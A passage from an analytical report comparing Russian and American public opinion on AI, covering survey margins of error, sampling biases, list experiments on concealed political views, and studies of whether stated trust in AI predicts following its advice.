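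Both surveys therefore have meaningful margins of error. Pew's is 1.6 points, and VCIOM's journal gives a maximum of 2.5 to 3.1 points for VCIOM's polls. Using the larger figure gives a margin of √(1.6² + 3.1²), or about 3.5 points, on a difference between the countries. The 25-point gap in concern is about seven times that margin. The 5-point gap in perceived risk is only slightly larger than the margin, and the 1-point gap on governing the country could easily be due to chance, especially as Pew put that question to only half of its respondents.

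VCIOM describes both groups as internet users, but Pew's percentages are shares of all American adults, including people it reached by phone. The Russian survey left out everyone who is offline. If 15% of Russian adults are offline and half of them are mainly concerned about AI, the share of all Russian adults who are mainly concerned would be about 29% (0.85 × 25 + 0.15 × 50). Even if all the offline adults were mainly concerned, it would be 36%, still well below the American 50%.

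Limiting both sides to internet users, as VCIOM's description implies, would change the American figure very little, because only about one American adult in 20 is offline. Even if all of them were mainly concerned, the share among the rest would be (50 − 5)/0.95, or about 47%, down from 50%. The restriction makes Russians look somewhat calmer than they are, but it can't explain most of the gap.

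Joining an online panel takes some comfort with technology, and VCIOM gave people only two days to respond, the Victory Day holiday and the Sunday after it. Both probably favoured people who are online a lot. But if half of Russian internet users were mainly concerned, the survey would show 25% only if the others were three times as likely to end up in it (50/(50 + 3 × 50)). That is hard to believe of a panel recruited by random dialling, particularly after weighting.

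The surveys also differ in how many people gave no answer. The three Russian shares add up to 93%, so about 7% presumably couldn't say, compared with 1% in Pew's survey. In an earlier pair of VCIOM and Pew surveys, reported by the site bizon.ru, 49% of Russians and 60% of Americans would be uncomfortable if a doctor relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment, while almost the same shares, 40% and 39%, would be comfortable. Russians were less often uncomfortable only because more of them (11% against 1%) took neither side. In the 2026 survey, though, counting all 7% as concerned would raise the share of concerned Russians to just 32%.

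Translation may account for a few more points. "Concerned" is a mild word in English, while the Russian verb in Argumenty Nedeli's report, *bespokoit*, is closer to "worries". Some people who would say they are concerned about AI might not say that it worries them.

### Pew's newer figures

VCIOM's American figures were 11 months older than its Russian ones. Pew asked the question again on 22–28 June 2026, about six weeks after VCIOM's interviews. In Pew Research Center (2026), 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited. With these newer figures, the gap between the two countries grows from 25 to 27 points for concern and from 11 to 12 for excitement, but both changes are within the margin of error.

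American opinion was much closer to Russia's a few years ago. In 2021, 37% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, 18% were mainly excited and 45% were equally concerned and excited. Most of the change came between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months after ChatGPT's release, when the share who were mainly concerned rose from 38% to 52%. The overall share has hardly changed since, but young adults are the exception. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern among Americans under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026.

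Russia could be at the stage the United States had reached in 2021, although Russians have also had chatbots for more than three years and have not become alarmed the way Americans did in 2023.

In September РИА Новости reported a CNN poll in which three quarters of Americans viewed AI's development with fear and worry rather than hope and excitement. Comparing this with VCIOM's 25% would double the apparent gap, but CNN's figure is probably higher because its question didn't let people say they felt both equally. More than a third of Americans choose that answer when Pew offers it.

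### High risks without much concern

Almost as many Russians as Americans rate the risks of AI as high (52% and 57%). They differ more on the benefits, which 41% of Russians and 25% of Americans rate as high. Since 25% of Russians and 50% of Americans are mainly concerned about AI, at least 27% of Russian respondents and 7% of American respondents must rate the risks as high without being mainly concerned.

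"Calm" is a slightly misleading word for the Russian attitude, because many Russians seem to consider AI dangerous but still worth having.

Russians and Americans also agree on most of the limits. About six in ten in each country want AI kept out of government, and nearly three quarters want it kept out of religion. Learning that AI had recommended a treatment would bother Russians as much as Americans. The largest gap over a specific use is in searching for financial crimes, which involves going through large amounts of data. TASS reported that Russians were generally more willing to give AI this kind of work. These answers fit VCIOM's ethics poll, in which most people saw AI as a helper that leaves the decision to a person.

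### Do Russians feel irreplaceable?

Valery Fedorov, VCIOM's director general, explained Russian optimism about AI in an interview carried by Prime in June. He said that Americans and western Europeans see AI as a threat to their jobs, while Russians believe they are unique individuals whom no AI could replace. He expected this attitude to last for quite a long time. In November he told RIA Novosti that almost all Russians think this way, but he called the belief an illusion and was sure that fear would grow once they lost it. The two forecasts are compatible, but neither is easy to test because he gave no date for the change.

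Fedorov didn't cite a survey for the claim that almost everyone feels this way, and a poll by the bank VTB contradicts it. VTB questioned 1,500 adults in February 2026. About 25% of respondents feared that their employer would replace them with AI within 5 to 10 years, according to www1.ru's *A Quarter of Russians Fear Losing Their Jobs Due to AI*.

The share among people with jobs may be higher still. A little under two thirds of Russian adults have jobs. If the same was roughly true of VTB's sample, and the 25% is a share of everyone in it, including pensioners and others with no employer, then about 38% of the workers (25/0.65) were afraid. But VTB surveyed only towns and cities of more than 100,000 people, where more people do the office work that AI does best, so the national figure could be lower than VTB's.

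Sber's tracking study also counts against Fedorov's "almost without exception", since 39% of its respondents aged 18 to 30 considered their skills vulnerable to automation in 2025.

The weaker claim, that Russians fear for their jobs less than Americans do, could still be true, but VTB and Pew asked different questions. VTB asked about the respondent's own job, and three quarters did not report this fear. Pew's June 2026 survey asked about the number of jobs in the whole country over 20 years, and 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer, up from 64% in 2024. Irina, the invented bookkeeper, might expect AI to replace half of Russia's bookkeepers and still think her own boss needs her. She would count as worried in Pew's survey but not in VTB's. A fair test would ask people in both countries the same question about their own jobs.

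Even if Fedorov is right about jobs, they may explain only a small part of the gap. In 2025 Pew asked Americans who rated AI's risks as high for their main reason. Only 9% named job loss, which is about 5% of all adults (0.09 × 57). Three times as many, 27%, named the weakening of human abilities and relationships. If nobody had worried about jobs, the American risk figure might have fallen to the Russian one, but that gap was small to begin with. (Job loss may weigh more in people's minds now, since expectations of it have risen since then.)

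South Korea fits Fedorov's explanation less well. In Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries, 76% of people in both South Korea and Australia expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, the highest share in any country surveyed, according to the Russian news site APN. Yet Australians were the most concerned about AI, while South Korea was one of the few countries where more people were excited than concerned. Expecting job losses is evidently not enough to make people worried about AI.

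If Russians do feel safe in their jobs, the reason may be the labour market rather than a belief in their own uniqueness. Russian unemployment was only a little over 2% in 2025, and employers were short of workers. People who could find another job quickly have less to fear from losing their present one to AI. If this explanation is right, fear would grow when the labour market weakens, even if people still believed they were unique.

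### News coverage and experience of AI

Russians may also be less worried because they hear fewer alarming stories. In VTB's poll, 7% of respondents had come across a case of someone losing a job to AI, while 21% had heard of one. Most of what people know about such cases is second-hand, so the number of stories in the news could easily affect how many fear that AI will take jobs.

Russians may worry less about AI than Americans do because of what their news contains, but not because they get less of it, since more Russians than Americans say they have heard a lot about AI. In the United States, the share who had heard a lot rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025, and concern rose with it. In Russia, awareness is wide but concern is low. Russian coverage of these polls also tends to present fear of AI as foreign. For example, Argumenty Nedeli headlined its report on the VCIOM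 survey "Russians fear artificial intelligence less than Americans". None of the surveys recorded what respondents read or watched, so this explanation is plausible but untested. VCIOM could test it by asking panel members where they get their news and comparing answers about AI across news sources.

Another possibility is that Russians are calmer because they use AI more. Among Russians, 19% say they interact with it almost constantly, against 5% of Americans, which seems to support this. However, the question is very broad. In its 2025 questionnaire, Pew defined AI as technology that learns human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, then asked for "just your impression" of how often people interact with it. Unlocking a phone with face recognition would count.

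American figures show how much it matters whether a survey asks about AI in general or about chatbots. In 2025, 46% of Americans said they interacted with AI at least once a day (5 + 26 + 15). A year later, 24% used chatbots daily and 51% didn't use them at all, according to Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society*. The 19% in Russia can't all be daily chatbot users either, unless many people exaggerated, because Mediascope puts the whole daily chatbot audience at 12%.

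Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that Americans are using chatbots more, but their views of AI still lean negative, even among younger adults. Two thirds of Americans under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over, but the two groups are about equally likely to be mainly concerned about AI (55% and 59%).

How people use AI might affect their fear of it more than how much they use it. Fedorov said in June that people use AI mainly for entertainment, such as making funny videos, and someone who uses it that way has little reason to fear it. But in his own organisation's July poll, many users called AI a working tool.

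VTB's respondents were also more positive than Americans about how AI affects the mind. In the VTB survey, 32% had noticed a good effect on their own memory, attention or thinking, and 17% a bad one. Pew asked Americans about people in general, and 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% expected it to make them better. People tend to judge themselves more kindly than they judge others, so the contrast is probably smaller than it looks. Still, it suggests that Russian optimism about AI extends beyond jobs.

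### Russia among other countries

Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries in 2025. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) gives the median for each answer, which is the figure for the country in the middle of the ranking.

| | More concerned | Both equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Median of 25 countries, 2025 | 34% | 42% | 16% |
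| Russia (internet users), May 2026 | 25% | 47% | 21% |

Concern in Russia is 9 points below the median, a gap about a third as large as the one with the United States. Mixed feelings were the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries, as in Russia. At the low end, 16% of South Koreans and 19% of Indians were mainly concerned, and only Italy matched the American level, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). VCIOM made Russians look exceptional by comparing them with Americans. A comparison with the typical country in Pew's survey could have shown that Russians are somewhat more relaxed about AI than most.

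The Russian answers are more unusual for a rich country. In 2026 Pew extended the survey to 37 countries, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Silver, Wike, Fagan and colleagues, 2026) reports that concerns are especially widespread where incomes are high. The expectation of job losses follows the same pattern, as *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) also notes. The World Bank moved Russia into its high-income group in 2024, so income alone would predict more worry than VCIOM found. But South Korea and Israel are also rich, and in both countries more people are excited than concerned.

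Russia was not one of the 25 countries, and it was almost certainly not one of the 37. APN, a Russian news site, mentions 21 of the 37 in its summary but not Russia, and it is very unlikely to have left out its own country's results.

The other large international surveys also leave out Russia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of data on AI, covers public opinion in more than 30 countries, drawing on Pew, the Ipsos AI Monitor and the survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne. Russia wasn't in the KPMG survey or in recent editions of the Ipsos one. Stanford HAI found Southeast Asians the most optimistic and North Americans and Europeans more sceptical, but where Russians would rank is unknown.

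"Global" averages leave Russians out, but that is not evidence that Russians think differently. The only Russian answers to Pew's questions come from a state-owned pollster, which chose the questions and the country to compare. Nobody else has checked the answers. The independent Levada Center could do so fairly cheaply by adding Pew's question on concern and excitement to one of its regular polls.

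### Use in the Czech Republic and Ukraine

Comparisons of use are even less certain than comparisons of opinion. In March and April 2026 CVVM, the Czech Academy of Sciences' polling centre, found that 72% of Czechs used AI tools at least sometimes, 51% used them weekly and 27% never did (*Umělá inteligence (AI)*, 2026). CVVM normally uses a quota sample, in which interviewers look for set numbers of people of each age, sex and level of education. VCIOM's poll on use implies that 66–72% of Russian adults used AI in the past year and 38–42% used it weekly. On these figures, about the same share of Russians as Czechs have used AI, but a smaller share use it weekly.

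The difference could be real, since Czechs can open ChatGPT without a VPN. It could also come from the questions, because CVVM asked about "tools using AI", which may include translators and voice assistants, while VCIOM asked about neural networks.

Whether Russians use AI more than Ukrainians depends on the survey method. January's random phone survey put Ukrainian use at under 40%, far below the Russian level, while March's app survey put it at 85%, clearly above the Russian level.

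## Experiments on whether survey answers can be believed

A poll that reaches the right people can still mislead if respondents hide what they think, or say they trust AI and then ignore its advice. Experiments can test for both. Experiments on political questions suggest that some Russians hide their views, though probably fewer than the best-known results imply, and AI is a much safer subject than the war in Ukraine. The weak link between trust and behaviour is a bigger problem. In a British experiment, general trust in technology hardly predicted whether people followed AI's advice.

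### How a list experiment works

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a view without any of them stating it openly. Suppose a pollster wants to know how many of 1,000 people really trust AI, and splits them at random into two groups of 500.

1. The first group sees a list of three things: weather forecasts, advertising and horoscopes. Each person says how many of the three they trust, but not which. If 70% trust forecasts, 20% advertising and 30% horoscopes, the average answer is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.2.
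2. The second group sees the same list with AI added, and its average answer is 1.75.
3. Because chance decided who went into which group, the second group would also have averaged about 1.2 without AI on the list. The extra 0.55 comes from AI, so about 55% trust it.
4. The pollster then asks the first group directly whether they trust AI. If 61% say yes, about 6% claim a trust they don't have.

Irina, the invented bookkeeper, trusts forecasts and AI, so she answers "two", and nobody can tell which two she means. But a person who answers "none" or "all four" reveals whether they trust AI.

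The method is also imprecise, because the answers about forecasts and horoscopes add noise. In this example, the margin of error on the 55% is about 10 points, compared with 3 points for a direct question to all 1,000 people, so the 6-point gap could easily be due to chance. Cutting the margin to 3 points would take about 12,000 respondents.

### Support for Putin and for the war

In January and March 2015, the Levada Center included list experiments about President Putin in its national surveys for a group of American political scientists, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*. In January, respondents supported an average of 1.11 people on the list without Putin and 1.92 on the list with him, according to IStories' *Why the Discussion of Putin's Support Has Lost Its Meaning* (2024). The difference implies 81% support for Putin, about 5 points less than ordinary polls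 showed at the time. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) put his support at about 80% and concluded that it was largely genuine.

The same researchers ran more list experiments between late 2020 and mid-2022. Taken at face value, the results put Putin's support 10 to 20 points lower than the polls did, as Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues report in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?* But the team also tried a list of foreign politicians with Fidel Castro as the added name. Russians have little reason to hide their opinion of Castro, yet his support was nine points lower in the list experiment than when people were asked directly, according to PONARS Eurasia. People apparently undercount when a list gets longer. If they did the same with Putin, only 1 to 11 points of the gap would come from people hiding their real opinion.

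This undercounting can't be the same for every list, though. Adding nine points to the 81% of January 2015 would give 90%, more than the 86% or so who openly said they supported Putin, and it is hard to believe that many Russians were hiding their support for him.

The best-known experiment on the war is Chapkovski and Schaub's *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (2022). On 4 April 2022 they questioned 3,000 people on Toloka, a Yandex site that pays users for small online tasks. Respondents said how many items on a list they supported, but not which ones. The list contained monthly payments to poor families, same-sex marriage, state measures to prevent abortion and, for half the respondents, "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine". Asked directly, 68% supported those actions, but the estimate from the list was 53%. Weighting by sex, age and education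 narrowed the gap from 15 points to 10 (71% when asked directly and 61% from the list).

The gap was widest among people who avoid risks, 66% of whom expressed support when asked directly, compared with 46% by the list method. If they made up half the sample, the figures for risk-takers must have been roughly 70% and 60%. Undercounting should affect both groups, so the extra 10 points in the gap among people who avoid risks are a better sign of fear than the 15-point gap across the whole sample. Even that difference could partly be chance, since both groups were small for this method.

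People may also hide their views for reasons other than fear. In a follow-up, Chapkovski and Schaub found that 87% of people who got most of their news from television said they supported the war when asked directly, but the list experiment showed about the same support among them as among everyone else. The two researchers took this as evidence that some respondents were giving the answer they thought was socially appropriate.

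### People who don't answer

A list experiment can't account for people who hang up. Russian sociologists worry about them as well as about insincere answers, according to *Problem of Response Rates in Surveys on the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict* (2024). In April 2022 the Levada Center found that 56% of respondents, and 75% of those who disapproved of the country's leadership, thought most Russians were afraid to give their opinion in polls. If those who disapproved were right about people like themselves, polls probably under-represent critics of the government.

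The evidence on response rates is less alarming. Chronicles, an independent Russian polling project, saw some decline, for example during mobilisation, but describes its rates as relatively stable overall. It adds that participation in polls has been falling worldwide for 30 years. Levada's Denis Volkov has disputed claims that response rates in Russia collapsed in 2022 and that only government supporters still take part. Outsiders often can't check, because pollsters don't always publish how many people refused. The Insider, a Russian investigative site, made this complaint about a wartime poll in which approval of Putin reached 83%.

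Even if the response rate is stable, the mix of people who answer can change and bias the results. Suppose 60% of a population support a policy, and 20% of both supporters and opponents answer a phone poll. If supporters then become more willing to talk, so that 24% of them answer but only 14% of opponents do, the overall response rate is still 20% (0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 14), but measured support rises from 60% to 72% (14.4/20).

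### Do Russians hide their views of AI?

Nobody appears to have run a list experiment on trust in AI in Russia, so the political results are the only guide. The main reason to think they apply to AI is that the state promotes it and has a target for public trust in it. Respondents who don't fear arrest for what they say about a chatbot may still sense which answer is considered modern and patriotic. The result for television viewers suggests that this kind of pressure can affect answers.

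But criticising AI is legal, and Russians do it freely when pollsters ask. Only 6% told VCIOM that AI can already make ethical decisions, and 69% told Sber that they would rather deal with a person than a chatbot. Respondents anxious to please the state or its largest bank would probably have spoken more favourably of AI.

Insincerity therefore probably inflates trust in AI by a few points at most. Even if 5 of Ozon's 61 points came from insincere answers, a majority of its respondents would still trust AI. Non-response is the larger worry, because people with no interest in AI have little reason to finish a questionnaire about it, even if they aren't afraid to answer.

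### Stated trust and following AI's advice

No published Russian study appears to have measured people's trust in AI and then recorded whether the same people took its advice. The *TrustAI* project at the Higher School of Economics calls the mechanisms of trust in AI agents "poorly understood, particularly in the Russian-language context". It plans 30 to 35 interviews to prepare a questionnaire.

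In the closest Russian experiment, *Whom We Trust More* (Vinokurov and Sadovskaya, 2023), participants played a stock-market game with advice from either AI or a human trading expert. Over 800 decisions, those who followed the human's advice traded more actively. The researchers treated this activity as a measure of trust, which is debatable, since a cautious player may trust advice and still bet little on it. They submitted the paper in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out.

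The most useful foreign study is a British one, *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026). It gave each of 385 people a description of a patient. Participants chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and waiting at home, then read advice from an OpenAI model and chose again. The AI's advice differed from the first choice of 146 participants, who could then switch or keep their answer.

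General willingness to trust technology had a correlation of only 0.07 with switching, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Trust in the particular piece of advice had a correlation of 0.35. If half of the participants were trusting and half followed the advice, a correlation of 0.07 would mean that 53.5% of the trusting people followed it, compared with 46.5% of the others. With a correlation of 0.35, the shares would be 67.5% and 32.5%.

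Participants rated their trust after deciding. If anything, this should have strengthened the link, because people who have just taken advice may persuade themselves that it was good. But one decision is a noisy measure of how much someone relies on AI, and noise weakens correlations. This noise affects the 0.07 and the 0.35 equally, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

Other experiments found a stronger link when people rated the system they were using. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust in the AI and following its recommendations in a fact-checking experiment. People who trusted the AI less were more likely to check the underlying evidence. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a 2025 experiment with dermatologists in which trust explained 5.8% of the variation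 in how much they relied on AI. The more trusting doctors were better at accepting correct advice but worse at resisting wrong advice.

| Task | Trust in what | Correlation with following AI | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice, UK | technology in general | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Health advice, UK | the system, on a standard questionnaire | 0.24 | 6% |
| Dermatologists' decisions | the system | 0.24 | 5.8% |
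| Health advice, UK | the particular advice | 0.35 | 12% |
| Fact-checking | the system | 0.425 | 18% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. Ozon's question, which asks about trusting AI without naming a product or task, is most like the first row.

The government aims to raise general trust from 55% to 80%. If the British result held in Russia and trust caused reliance, meeting that target would increase the share of people who follow a given piece of advice by only about 2 points (25 × 0.07). At the upper end of the correlation's margin of error, 0.23, the increase would be about 6 points.

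People can also rely on AI more than they say they would. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had American students discuss reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and the students saw the correct answer each time. On a fifth question, 61% still switched to the model's answer. Yet afterwards this group rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7.

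The 61% is less striking than it looks, because the students were very unsure about the fifth question and about 40% would have switched by guesswork. In another of the experiments, which used questions that participants had answered correctly and confidently, only 21% gave in to a model with the same bad record when they learned the right answers along the way. Without this feedback, 48% followed the model that had always been wrong and 38% followed the one that had always been right. People who ask a chatbot for everyday advice often never find out whether it was right, so the 53% of Anketolog's users who say they regularly act on such advice may have had little chance to learn when not to.

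Higher trust may not change what people do when real money is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants rated a chatbot adviser as far more trustworthy than a human one. But they gave the charity an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Both kinds of adviser suggested about £36 when they named a sum, but the chatbot's group did not end up closer to that figure than the human adviser's group, as it should have if people had acted on their greater trust in the chatbot.

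### What the word "AI" does to the answer

The name of a technology can change how much people trust it. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) tested several names for automated systems that make decisions about people. The technology site Tech Monitor reported that when the system's job was to assign work, respondents considered "artificial intelligence" less trustworthy and less fair than the alternatives, and rated "statistical model" highest. The system's task mattered more than its name. The name may also affect behaviour. In *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (2026), Chacon, Montecino and colleagues found that calling a system an "algorithm" rather than a "chatbot" changed both what people preferred and what they did.

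*Authorship Attribution and Trust in AI-Generated Scientific Texts* (Matveev and Matveeva, 2026) describes a Russian experiment in which 183 volunteers, mostly students, read the same AI-written text about superconductors. The text scored 5.6 out of 7 for trust without a label, 4.1 with a note that AI had generated it, and 5.4 when the note added that a human had edited it. The paper says the label "halved" trust, but a fall from 5.6 to 4.1 is about a quarter. The researchers asked participants what they intended to do with the text but didn't check whether they did it. Still, the result fits VCIOM's finding that people accept AI more readily when a person makes the final decision.

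Of the July 2026 questions, Ozon's is the one where wording is most likely to have affected the answers, because it relied on the term "AI" alone. VCIOM's poll on use asked what people had done with neural networks, and Rambler&Co named AI assistants and listed tasks for them. Rambler&Co's question has a bigger problem than wording, which is that it apparently gave respondents no way to refuse. Ozon could have measured the effect of its wording by asking a random half of its respondents about "neural networks" instead.

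It isn't clear whether the wording raised or lowered the 61%. "Artificial intelligence" was an unpopular name in the experiment on terminology, which may have lowered the figure, but the term also covers familiar tools such as route planners, which may have raised it.
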